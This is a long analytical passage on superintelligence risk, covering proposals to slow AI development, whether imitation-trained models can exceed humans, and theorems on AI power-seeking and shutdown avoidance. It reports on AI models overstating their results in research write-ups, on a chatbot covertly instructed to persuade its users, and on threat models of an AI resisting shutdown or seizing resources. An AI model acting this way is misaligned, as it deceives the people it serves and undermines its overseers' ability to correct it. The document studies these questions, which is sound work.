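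People have several times given up something they could have built. Olson cites leading biologists who in 1974 called for a voluntary moratorium on certain gene-splicing experiments. In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with safety rules that required more secure laboratories for riskier experiments. Regulators relaxed the rules over the following years as the experiments proved safer than feared.

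Asilomar is therefore a precedent for slowing down while people learn, not for giving up a technology. It was also much easier, because the scientists were a small community, mostly at universities, and government agencies could refuse to fund anyone who broke the rules. No company stood to lose billions of dollars, and the pause lasted less than a year.

Human cloning is an example of restraint that has lasted. After Scottish researchers announced the cloned sheep Dolly in 1997, many countries banned the cloning of babies, and nobody has credibly shown that one has been born since. But hardly anyone wanted a cloned baby, and an army gains nothing from having one. More people could see a use for editing the genes of embryos, and a single scientist broke the norm against it. In 2018 He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos, and a Chinese court sent him to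 prison. That failure affected a few children, but if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the world could not recover from even one failure with superintelligence.

The ban on ozone-destroying chemicals was helped by affordable substitutes. Scientists could also measure the damage while there was still time to repair it, whereas a runaway superintelligence might give no such warning.

Olson's other example is the United Arab Emirates, which agreed not to enrich uranium. This may be the closest parallel, since the country gets nuclear electricity from imported fuel without the means to make material for a bomb. Similarly, most countries could use AI without training the most advanced systems. But the Emirates could give up enrichment because other countries still enriched uranium and sold them fuel, whereas a ban on superintelligence would have to include the countries best at building it.

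Such a ban would also need inspectors. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme. The treaty gave nobody the power to inspect it. An AI project is harder to hide than a biology laboratory, because the largest data centres use as much electricity as a city. But Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* notes that the amount of computing infrastructure also complicates any effort to monitor or enforce a slowdown. And as software becomes more efficient, an equally capable project will fit into a smaller building, so a ban that inspectors can enforce today may be unenforceable in ten years.

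People have given up powerful technologies before. None of those cases combined enormous profits, military value and the need for nearly everyone to comply, so they don't establish that a ban on superintelligence would hold.

### Calls to stop and calls to slow down

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning think tank, published a Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, and so did people who agree on little else, including Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump.

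People inside the companies have mostly asked for something milder. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports on a July statement, "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories, some of them senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case a slowdown becomes necessary. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self improvement* finds three claims implicit in the statement: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would pose serious risks, and that having the option to slow down is a good way to deal with them. Someone could accept the first two and still doubt the third, for example because rivals abroad might not slow down.

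*Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who by September believed that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed "for much longer". He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies agreed on shared safety standards.

A few days later Amodei proposed a plan for slowing the whole industry. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have, so the evaluators could check whether it kept its safety promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with governments helping where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access and has since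 begun working with them.

Amodei wants to gain an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability, without halting training. He thinks researchers could use the time to greatly reduce the risk. He says a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently, and compares studying the alignment of those models to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine" for alignment research.

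Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to the proposal to slow down, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). Karpf agrees that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but he objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially when the company proposing to slow down is winning. Olson thinks the plan is too weak. She argues that if Amodei really believes AI could kill everyone within a few years, he should halt his company's work on systems that build their own successors.

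The Future of Life Institute made that charge more harshly on November 18 in *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), which announced a statement signed by the psychologist Steven Pinker, the historian Rutger Bregman and Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf, among others. The signatories want to curb Anthropic's political influence and reject what they call its "reckless bid for technological dominance". The institute says that Anthropic warns the public about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as an advantage, and that earlier in 2026 the company dropped a promise to pause unsafe development.

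Amodei's defence is that a leading company can pull the others towards safer practices. He says that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that it would stop if it believed AI could not be built safely. Both sides could be right about the facts, because a company can sincerely prefer that everyone slow down and still go fast as long as the others do. That is a reason to doubt voluntary promises and to want rules that bind every company at once.

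### What the law requires

Current law deals with loss of control mainly by requiring companies to study and report on the risk. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks and to report serious incidents. Companies can show compliance by following a code of practice, which lists loss of control as one of four risks they must examine. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their methods for handling catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades its developer's control. Neither law prohibits building superintelligence, and the maximum penalty under California's is $1 million per violation, a trivial sum for companies of this size.

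Amodei's November essay outlines stronger legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and outside evaluators inside the companies. It would also pace the most advanced development in general and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocates industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's.

In November, President Trump indicated that he would accept some AI rules, but not strict ones. Early in the month, Reuters reported him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On November 19, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that the bad elements of AI need careful management but that his government opposes "any form of robust regulation", a position that would be hard to reconcile with mandatory speed limits.

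International rules are even more limited. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. More recently the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could help the two governments recognise an accident before either mistakes it for an attack. It would not limit what either country builds, though the negotiators of any future limit would need such a channel.

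### Inevitability as a political claim

Some critics think talk of inevitability is a large part of the problem. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025), who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, argues that people with money and influence manufacture the inevitability they describe. When executives say that nobody can stop progress, he writes, "what they mean is, you can't stop us". In his account, investors fund general AI because it seems near, researchers join the companies that have the money, and governments put off regulation so as not to handicap their own firms. Other kinds of AI research then run short of money and people, and the prediction starts to look correct.

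O'Sullivan also thinks that the subject distracts from present harms, such as software that monitors warehouse workers' every movement, and that it makes AI companies look like humanity's indispensable guardians. That may explain why some executives like to talk about superintelligence, but it doesn't show that they are wrong, since people can profit from true predictions too. His remedies include requiring developers to demonstrate that a system is safe before they release it and setting international limits on the most dangerous research. Many people who fear a takeover also want these measures.

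Amodei (2026) makes a related point about disaster in *The Adolescence of Technology*, calling the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". It could fulfil itself if researchers gave up on safety or if voters decided that no law would help. Yet the essay also describes humanity's passage into the age of powerful AI as "both turbulent and inevitable". Amodei thus denies that the technology must end badly but accepts that it must arrive. O'Sullivan attacks that second belief, and Olson finds it behind the companies' view that the "good guys" must get there first.

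One reply is that naming a strong incentive does not create it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes another passage of the essay, in which Amodei calls AI "such a glittering prize" that civilisation will find it very hard to restrain, with trillions of dollars a year at stake. A firm that can get $100,000 worth of work from $5,000 worth of computing will want to do so even if nobody uses the word "inevitable". Any plan to restrain AI has to account for this incentive, because laws that assume it is weak would fail.

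The reply is right about firms that buy AI to save money. It is less convincing about the race between governments, which depends on what each believes about the other. A government certain that its rival will never stop has no reason to propose a treaty, and the rival, seeing no proposal, becomes equally certain. Saying that restraint is impossible therefore helps to make it impossible. Such beliefs can also change quickly. In January 2026 Amodei thought that even substantially slowing AI was untenable. By September he was proposing a coordinated slowdown, although the potential rewards of AI were no smaller.

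## Whether imitation stops at the human level

A coordinated slowdown is worth its drawbacks only if AI would otherwise become dangerously capable, and some people think present training methods prevent that. Language models learn from human writing, so on this view they can at best be as good as the people who wrote it. A company could still run many fast copies of such a model, but no copy would have an idea that a human couldn't.

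### Predicting text and writing it

A language model in training reads part of a text and gives a probability to every word that could come next. The penalty for a bad guess, called the loss, is

loss = −ln p

where p is the probability the model gave to the word that really came next. A probability of 90 percent costs about 0.11, 50 percent costs 0.69, and 1 percent costs 4.6. Training changes the model's numbers to bring the average loss down as far as possible.

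This formula has no term for human ability. The loss can keep falling until nothing predictable is left in the text, and people are far from that point. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Buck Shlegeris and colleagues, 2022) reports that people did worse at the same guessing task than even fairly small models.

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, gave examples of text that is much harder to predict than to write. Suppose a web page lists the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. The writer only had to multiply 101 by 113 to get 11,413. A model predicting the page gets 11,413 first and has to work out the two primes from it, which is far harder than multiplying when the primes are very large. Similarly, researchers can write a results section by reporting what happened in their experiment, but a model that predicts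 that section well has to know enough about the world to foresee the outcome.

Human mistakes are another example. Someone who could predict every spelling mistake in a friend's letters could forge a letter, mistakes included, without being a bad speller. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress, who can play an error-prone character without being equally error-prone herself.

He also called it "naked mathematical truth" that the training task is harder than being a human. Commenters on the essay objected that nobody can rank the two tasks, because a human brain also predicts what the senses will report next, and doing that perfectly would be just as hard. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes a similar comparison between brains and language models. Yudkowsky replied to the commenters that he was only rebutting the claim that a model trained to imitate human text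 has no reason to learn anything humans cannot do.

That narrower point holds despite the objection, but it concerns only what training rewards. As another commenter pointed out, models of a realistic size, trained on a realistic amount of text, may never learn to predict that well.

Even a superb predictor would write like the people it predicts. A model that learned to predict a weak chess player would make the same blunders when playing in that player's style, because a better move would be a wrong prediction. Next-word prediction doesn't limit a model to learning human-level ability, but any ability beyond that level won't show in its output unless something makes the model perform better than the people it imitates.

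### Mistakes that build up

Imitators can also do worse than their teachers. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed how small errors add up over a long task. A program that learns to drive from recordings of a good driver sees only the situations that good drivers get into. Once it drifts towards the edge of the road, the recordings don't show it how to get back, so it is likely to make further mistakes.

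Suppose the program has a small chance ε of making a mistake at each step. If it recovers at once, a task of T steps contains about εT bad steps on average. If it never recovers, every step after the first mistake is also bad, and the average is about εT²/2 as long as εT is small. The table uses ε = 0.001.

| Steps in the task | Expected bad steps if it always recovers | Expected bad steps if it never recovers |
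|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.055 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 |

Ross and Bagnell's bound on the damage likewise grows with the square of the task's length. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, without further assumptions, no imitation method can avoid this quadratic growth in the worst case.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay used the same idea to explain why the AI researcher Yann LeCun doubts that language models can get very far. Every word a model writes becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next one. The commenter had seen ChatGPT analyse a chess game and write that a queen had been captured when it was still on the board. The model then continued as if the queen were gone, and its later moves degenerated into nonsense.

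More recent theory makes this less of a barrier. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed imitators that train with the same loss as language models and use the same parameters at every step. If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, the damage from the imitator's errors grows only in proportion to the length of the task. If the task has a single score at the end, length need not matter. When they trained imitators to control a simulated walking robot and to play an Atari game, longer tasks did not widen the gap with the expert. But they found that the damage can again grow with the square of the length when the expert's choices vary in the same situation, as human writers' choices do.

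Physical skills are harder to imitate safely. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) describes seemingly harmless control problems in which errors grow exponentially with the length of the task. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) notes that errors tend to be milder when the imitator chooses from a fixed list of options. A language model does this when it chooses its next word. Compounding errors are therefore likely to be a bigger problem for a machine that imitates how a surgeon operates than for one that imitates how a surgeon writes reports.

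People make mistakes in long projects too, but they can finish because they notice and fix their mistakes. A model trained only to imitate polished work gets little practice at this. It can get that practice by training on its own attempts, but then it is no longer only imitating.

Richard Sutton has a more basic objection to imitation. He told Patel in their interview that language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. He argued that training on text shows them what people said without giving them a standard for the right thing to say. Patel replied that models had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so they seemed to have the goal of getting problems right. Sutton answered that mathematics is different because a machine can work out the consequences of mathematical assumptions by computation, but has to learn the consequences of acting in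 the physical world from experience.

### How an imitator can beat its teachers

In chess, models trained to imitate people can outplay the people they learned from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on records of human games from the website Lichess. The training data contained the moves and results as text, but not the rules, pictures of the board or the players' ratings. One model learned only from players rated up to 1,000, another from players up to 1,300 and a third from players up to 1,500. The first two reached a rating of about 1,500, higher than anyone they had learned from, but the third did not surpass the players in its training data.

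The improvement depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how often a model picks a move other than the one it rates most likely. At a temperature of 1, the model makes each move as often as it predicts people would. Near 0, it almost always makes the most common move.

Suppose players find the best move in a certain position 40 percent of the time. They might scatter their mistakes over many other moves, or most players might fall for the same trap.

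| | Scattered mistakes | Shared mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Players who find the best move | 40% | 40% |
| Players who make the most popular mistake | 10% | 55% |
| Players who make any other mistake | 50% | 5% |
| Imitator finds the best move at temperature 1 | 40% | 40% |
| Imitator finds the best move near temperature 0 | 100% | 0% |

An AI that learns a game by imitating people in effect takes a vote among them on each move. The best move wins when their mistakes are scattered, but if most of them fall for the same trap, the AI will too, and it will play worse than the people it learned from.

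Zhang and colleagues proved that in their basic setup, an imitator at temperature 1 can never beat its best teacher, because its score is the average of its teachers' scores. At low temperature, the chess models gained most in a small number of positions, probably those where a weak player makes a losing mistake. The stronger players' games varied less in the positions that the researchers could compare. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is why the third model failed to improve. In their account, a player rated 1,000 resembles a 1,500 player who makes random errors, but a 1,500 player does not resemble a 2,000 player who does the same.

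Besides averaging, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also describes two other ways a model can outperform the experts it learns from. In skill selection, the model draws on whichever expert is good at the task. In skill generalisation, it does something that none of them could. For example, one expert might know who wrote a novel and another where that novelist was born. A model that learned from both could say where the novel's author was born, although neither expert could.

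This supports the version of the imitation argument about work. Each copy could be more consistent and better informed than any single employee, even before its owners run it faster. But averaging cannot correct an error that a whole profession shares, and Zhang and colleagues warned that their result is not evidence that models can devise solutions a human expert could not.

### Learning from results

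Reinforcement learning can work without any human examples. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) describes how DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero, the program that beat the original AlphaGo. DeepMind gave it the rules of Go but no human games. It began with random moves and played 4.9 million games against itself in three days.

Silver and colleagues also trained a similar network to imitate strong human players. It was better than the self-taught program at predicting professionals' next moves but worse at playing. The self-taught program beat it after less than a day of training.

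Today's language models learn both by imitation and from rewards, and imitation makes them good enough to start earning rewards. In 2024, a reviewer of Yudkowsky's essay called it "academic" to ask what a model trained only on human text might do.

Reinforcement learning needs a way to tell good results from bad ones. A game of Go has a winner, and a computer can check a proof. But no program can reliably assess whether a pension reform was wise, and the outcome takes decades to appear. Developers can ask people to judge the answers, but then training favours whatever looks right to those people. In subjects like pension policy, human judgement may limit a model long after it has passed the human level in mathematics.

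### Passing for human

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran the imitation game with 126 students and 158 people from a website for research volunteers. Each interrogator messaged a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. Jones and Bergen instructed some of the models to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. The table shows the results of 1,023 games.

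| Machine | Games in which the interrogator took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with the persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with the persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without it | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without it | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o without the persona | 21% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 fooled interrogators far more often than the 30 percent minimum Turing predicted, and they found it more convincing than the humans. In a repeat with fifteen-minute conversations, interrogators took GPT-5 for the human in 59 percent of games.

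These results are good evidence that a machine can deceive strangers in a short conversation, but they provide little evidence about its ability to work. Most interrogators made small talk, and only 12 percent of the games included questions about knowledge or reasoning. Not knowing something that an AI would know was one of the more reliable signs that someone was human. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test may measure how humanlike a system seems, which is no longer the same as how intelligent it is.

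Software can often spot machines that people miss. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested various systems on 557 pairs of conversations from the same experiment, asking which one in each pair involved two humans. The human interrogators had been right 55 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for the language model Claude Opus 4.6 and 89 percent for GPTZero, a commercial detector. But GPTZero's accuracy fell to 77 percent when it judged conversations one at a time, as a bank would have to judge a suspicious message with no human message to compare it with.

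Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, studied what distinguishes AI answers from human ones. People and models answered questions about short stories involving lies, irony and misunderstandings, and human judges tried to tell the answers apart. A simple statistical model could identify GPT-5's answers about 92 percent of the time from features such as punctuation and typing errors. The judges did much worse. They treated long answers as a sign of AI, which had worked for GPT-4 but no longer worked for GPT-5.

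GPT-5 was a far better judge than the humans. On a measure where 0 means guessing, it scored about 2 both at finding the AI's answer and at finding the human's, while people scored 0.77 and 0.27 respectively. This somewhat supports the idea that machines could come to read people better than people read machines. GPT-5's explanations were less reliable than its judgments. For example, it reported treating more detail as a sign of AI, but in its choices it treated detail as a sign of a human.

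### Persuasion

If an AI were only as persuasive as the people it imitates, it should lose to the most persuasive of them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this with 18,978 conversations in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. British participants rated their agreement with a political proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, did paid research and could win up to £1,000. The debaters shifted participants' ratings by 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did. The AI systems shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

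Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. This narrowed the gap but did not close it. The debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write replies of 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better or worse than the coached debaters.

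So the AI matched some of the world's best debaters message for message and beat them by writing faster and writing more. This strongly supports the argument from imitation, which predicts this kind of advantage. It also fits the earlier paper *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), which links a chatbot's persuasiveness to the number of factual claims it makes in a conversation, since a faster writer can make more of them.

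Chatbots can change what people do as well as what they think. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on political behaviour. In Hackenburg and colleagues' last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

But someone first has to have the conversation. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. At the end, some of the others had a single conversation in which the chatbot openly argued against their view.

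| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |

Even after Velez and colleagues added features to encourage talk about the economy, four in ten people who used the secretly persuasive chatbot never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. That only partly explains why the chatbot had less effect than one open conversation. If the whole effect came from the other six in ten, their attitudes moved by about 0.057 standard deviations, less than a sixth of the open conversation's effect. To avoid arousing suspicion, the chatbot could mention basic income only in passing.

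A company that controlled a popular chatbot would find it hard to steer the public without anyone noticing. An AI that wanted a few useful allies would have an easier task, since it could look for people who were happy to talk to it at length.

### Predicting what people will choose

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues tested prediction more directly. They further trained a Llama language model on more than ten million choices that over 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments, such as gambling games and memory tasks. They then checked the predictions of the resulting model, Centaur, on participants whose choices were not in the training data.

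Centaur's average loss was 0.44, against 0.56 for the specialised models that psychologists had built for particular experiments. This means that Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64 percent to the choice a person made, and the specialised models about 57 percent. Centaur achieved this improvement across many kinds of experiment, but it still failed to predict participants' choices quite often.

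The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur could behave in very unhuman ways outside the conditions it was trained on. In a test of short-term memory, it recalled up to 256 digits, while people usually recall about seven. This counts against Centaur as a theory of the human mind, but it is also a small example of an imitator exceeding the human level.

Centaur is evidence that machines can predict people, but only weak evidence that machines could outmanoeuvre them. Participants in an experiment choose from a few options under fixed rules. An AI trying to stop its operators from shutting it down would have to predict people who were watching it, talking to one another and free to do something it had not considered.

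### New mathematics and a failed research test

The best evidence that AI has gone beyond human work comes from mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. Mathematicians had been trying to prove this conjecture since 1859. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

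Claude could not have copied the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, because nobody had written one. It also could not have found a complete proof by taking a vote among the mathematicians in its training data, since all of them had failed. Levent Alpöge guided the approach, so the result does not show what Claude would have done alone. But *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

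Another result that month went against what many experts believed. The number of steps needed to multiply two large n-by-n tables of numbers grows as a power of n. Over several decades, researchers had lowered that power from 3 to about 2.37, and many expected the lowest possible power to be 2. Andreas Maier (2026) reported in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that an OpenAI system produced a proof that the lowest possible power is exactly 2.25. An imitator that adopted the most common expert opinion could well have answered 2, just as the chess imitator falls into the same trap as most of its teachers.

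These proofs refute the claim that systems which begin by imitating people must stop at the human level. They show more than the argument from imitation requires, which is only human-level work done quickly and in bulk. Sutton's distinction also allows for this kind of success, because an AI working on mathematics can try an idea, have a computer check it and try again without waiting for anything to happen in the physical world.

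A new idea in AI research may need expensive experiments whose results are hard to interpret. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, which tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had not seen the human method, ran experiments costing thousands of dollars. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the method, so their results cannot show whether they would have invented it.

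Kirgis and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between engineering and research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave AI agents two research questions whose answers were still unpublished. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both results.

The two tests cover only three research problems, and models are improving quickly enough that they may soon solve problems they failed to solve in October. For now, the results are evidence against the idea that a company could replace its best researchers with copies of a model and let the copies run. They are also relevant to recursive self-improvement, which requires AI to find better training methods as well as write the code for them.

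The models in Epoch AI's test also overstated their results in their write-ups. With 100,000 copies at work, people would have to separate real discoveries from many exaggerated ones, often by repeating the experiments. In mathematics, the proof assistant Lean can check proofs automatically.

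## Whether capable systems come to seek power

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined a machine that is told to prove the Riemann hypothesis and turns the whole planet into computers to work on it. It does this because more computers would help it find the proof, not because it wants to rule anyone. Great ability does not by itself make a system seek power, so anyone who predicts that AI will seize power needs a separate reason.

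### The chess robot and the paperclips

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, protect their goals from change, defend themselves and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

In a 2008 talk about the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It would play no more games if someone turned it off, so it has a reason to stop anyone who tries. More computing power would help it play, so it also has a reason to break into other machines and copy itself. He said it would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

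Chess programs have been far better than any human for years, and none has resisted being switched off. They choose between moves on a board and have no information about an off switch. Omohundro's argument applies only to a system that knows about the world beyond the board and can act in it. AI agents that read email and run software fit that description much better.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) divides the argument into two theses. One, the orthogonality thesis, holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. For example, a superintelligence might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly the ability to predict, plan and find means to an end. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall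 on a Tuesday. The man could be brilliant at planning despite this bizarre preference.

If the thesis is true, a sufficiently intelligent machine would not necessarily recognise that dominating people is wrong and therefore refrain. But the thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which are likely. *General Purpose Intelligence* defends the narrower claim that if people can build human-level AI, they can build it with any of an extremely broad range of goals. A real system's goals still depend on how its developers train it.

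Bostrom's other thesis is instrumental convergence. He lists five things that would help with almost any final goal: survival, keeping the goal unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Even a modest goal may not limit how many resources a system tries to acquire. An AI whose goal is to make 32 paperclips could make them and then keep acquiring resources to check that there were 32. Each check would add a little certainty, and the AI would have no reason to stop if checking had no downside. People would be an obstacle because they might interfere, and their bodies would be a source of useful material.

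Bostrom qualifies this more than many people who cite him. An agent with reliable advisers may not need more intelligence of its own. Expansion may also not be worthwhile for an agent that has equally powerful rivals or lacks efficient technology for using new resources. The case for acquiring resources without limit is clearest for a superintelligence with no serious rivals, which means one that already has a decisive advantage.

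### A theorem about keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave part of this argument a mathematical form. A small example contains the main idea. Suppose an agent has to choose between two doors. The first leads to a single final outcome, A. Behind the second, the agent can still choose between three outcomes, B, C and D. If someone assigns values to the four outcomes at random, each is equally likely to be the best, so the best one is behind the second door three times in four. With n outcomes behind the second door, the chance is

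n/(n + 1)

which is 90 percent for nine outcomes and 99 percent for ninety-nine.

Turner and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, for any values assigned to the outcomes, random or not, at least as many of the possible rearrangements favour the larger set of outcomes as favour the smaller one. For example, any four different values, such as 10, 7, 4 and 1, can be distributed among outcomes A, B, C and D in 24 ways. The highest value goes to A in six of these and to B, C or D in the other 18.

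They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals and measure it by how well the agent could do, on average, across those goals. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average is 0.5 behind the first door and 0.75 behind the second, so an agent that chooses the second door is seeking power in this sense.

Models of this kind usually represent shutdown as a single state the agent can never leave, like outcome A. An agent that keeps running can still reach many other states, so for most ways of assigning values, the best policy avoids shutdown. In Pac-Man, for example, the best policy under most possible scoring rules is to avoid being caught by a ghost immediately, even though most of those rules are nothing like the game's real scoring.

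The proof assumes that the agent always follows the best available policy, that there are finitely many states, and that the agent knows which one it is in. The result about shutdown also assumes that the agent cares about its average reward over an unlimited future. An agent that cared only about its next step would have no general reason to prefer an option that keeps more outcomes open later. This supports Kelsey Piper's suggestion that a system without long-term goals might be much safer.

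Having more options is not always better, either. Suppose one road leads to a junction from which a traveller can reach three towns, and another goes directly to two of them. The first road keeps more options open, but it is better only if the traveller prefers the third town, a one-in-three chance if preferences are random. Turner and colleagues use a similar example to show that seeking power can be a detour.

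"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" is cautious about applying its results to superintelligence. It proves that keeping options open tends to be the best policy, but only conjectures that agents would then take resources from others. It also notes that developers usually try to choose good rewards, so the rewards used in practice are not a random sample of all possible rewards.

### Turner's second thoughts

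The theorem assumes an optimal agent, but real systems rarely find the best possible policy. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) assumes only that the agent is retargetable, meaning that changing a setting such as its reward can redirect it to different outcomes. If most of the outcomes it could aim for require power, most settings will lead it to seek power. This can hold even for an agent that accepts any good enough result.

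Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies this to trained systems, but only "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on", which is a large condition. In an essay the same year, Turner argued that reward strengthens whatever behaviour led to it, and that the system need not make reward its goal. A dog that learns to sit for biscuits may just acquire the habit of sitting. He has since described optimal policies as a misleading way to think about alignment.

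Earlier, in *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, he had also softened his claims about an early version of the results because one of the links he had drawn between power and instrumental convergence was "a bit tautological". He still thought there was a strong conceptual argument for power-seeking.

### From wanting money to robbing banks

David Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) separates three claims: that power would help agents achieve many goals, that many agents would therefore pursue it, and that they would pursue it so far that humanity would permanently lose control if they succeeded. Thorstad thinks the argument for takeover needs the third claim, but the theorems support at most the first two. He says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares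 about other people, fairness and the law.

His example works because he has other values that restrain him. People who expect a superintelligence to seize power doubt that training would give it such values, and fear that it would end up with goals nobody chose. Thorstad replies that they have to justify these worries, and that they cannot rely on the theorems, which leave out almost everything about how developers choose and train a system.

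A newer paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), challenges the counting itself. Suppose a designer replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large group of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave, such as different ways of counting sheep. In the example with two doors, replacing outcome A with nine such states would put nine of the twelve possible outcomes behind the first door, so the best one would be there three times in four. The same reasoning that implied most agents would avoid shutdown would then imply that most would enter Dreamland.

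If that prediction is right, developers can easily make agents harmless. If it is wrong because a clever agent would see little difference between one way of counting sheep and another, then the number of outcomes is a poor guide to what an agent will do. A defender of the theorem can reply that most goals worth giving a machine concern the outside world, which an agent in Dreamland cannot affect. That is reasonable for an AI trained to run a company's warehouses, but it is an assumption about the agent's goals, and Thorstad objects that the theorem was supposed to work without one.

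Thorstad also tried a thought experiment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell on GPT-4o. Russell had imagined a superintelligence with the goal of curing cancer as quickly as possible, which gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would consider this, it refused and said that its aim would be to save lives and prevent suffering. This is good evidence that language models do not take instructions as literally as older thought experiments assumed. It is much weaker evidence about how a model would act, since people sometimes steal even when they can explain why stealing is wrong.

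### A superintelligence with random desires

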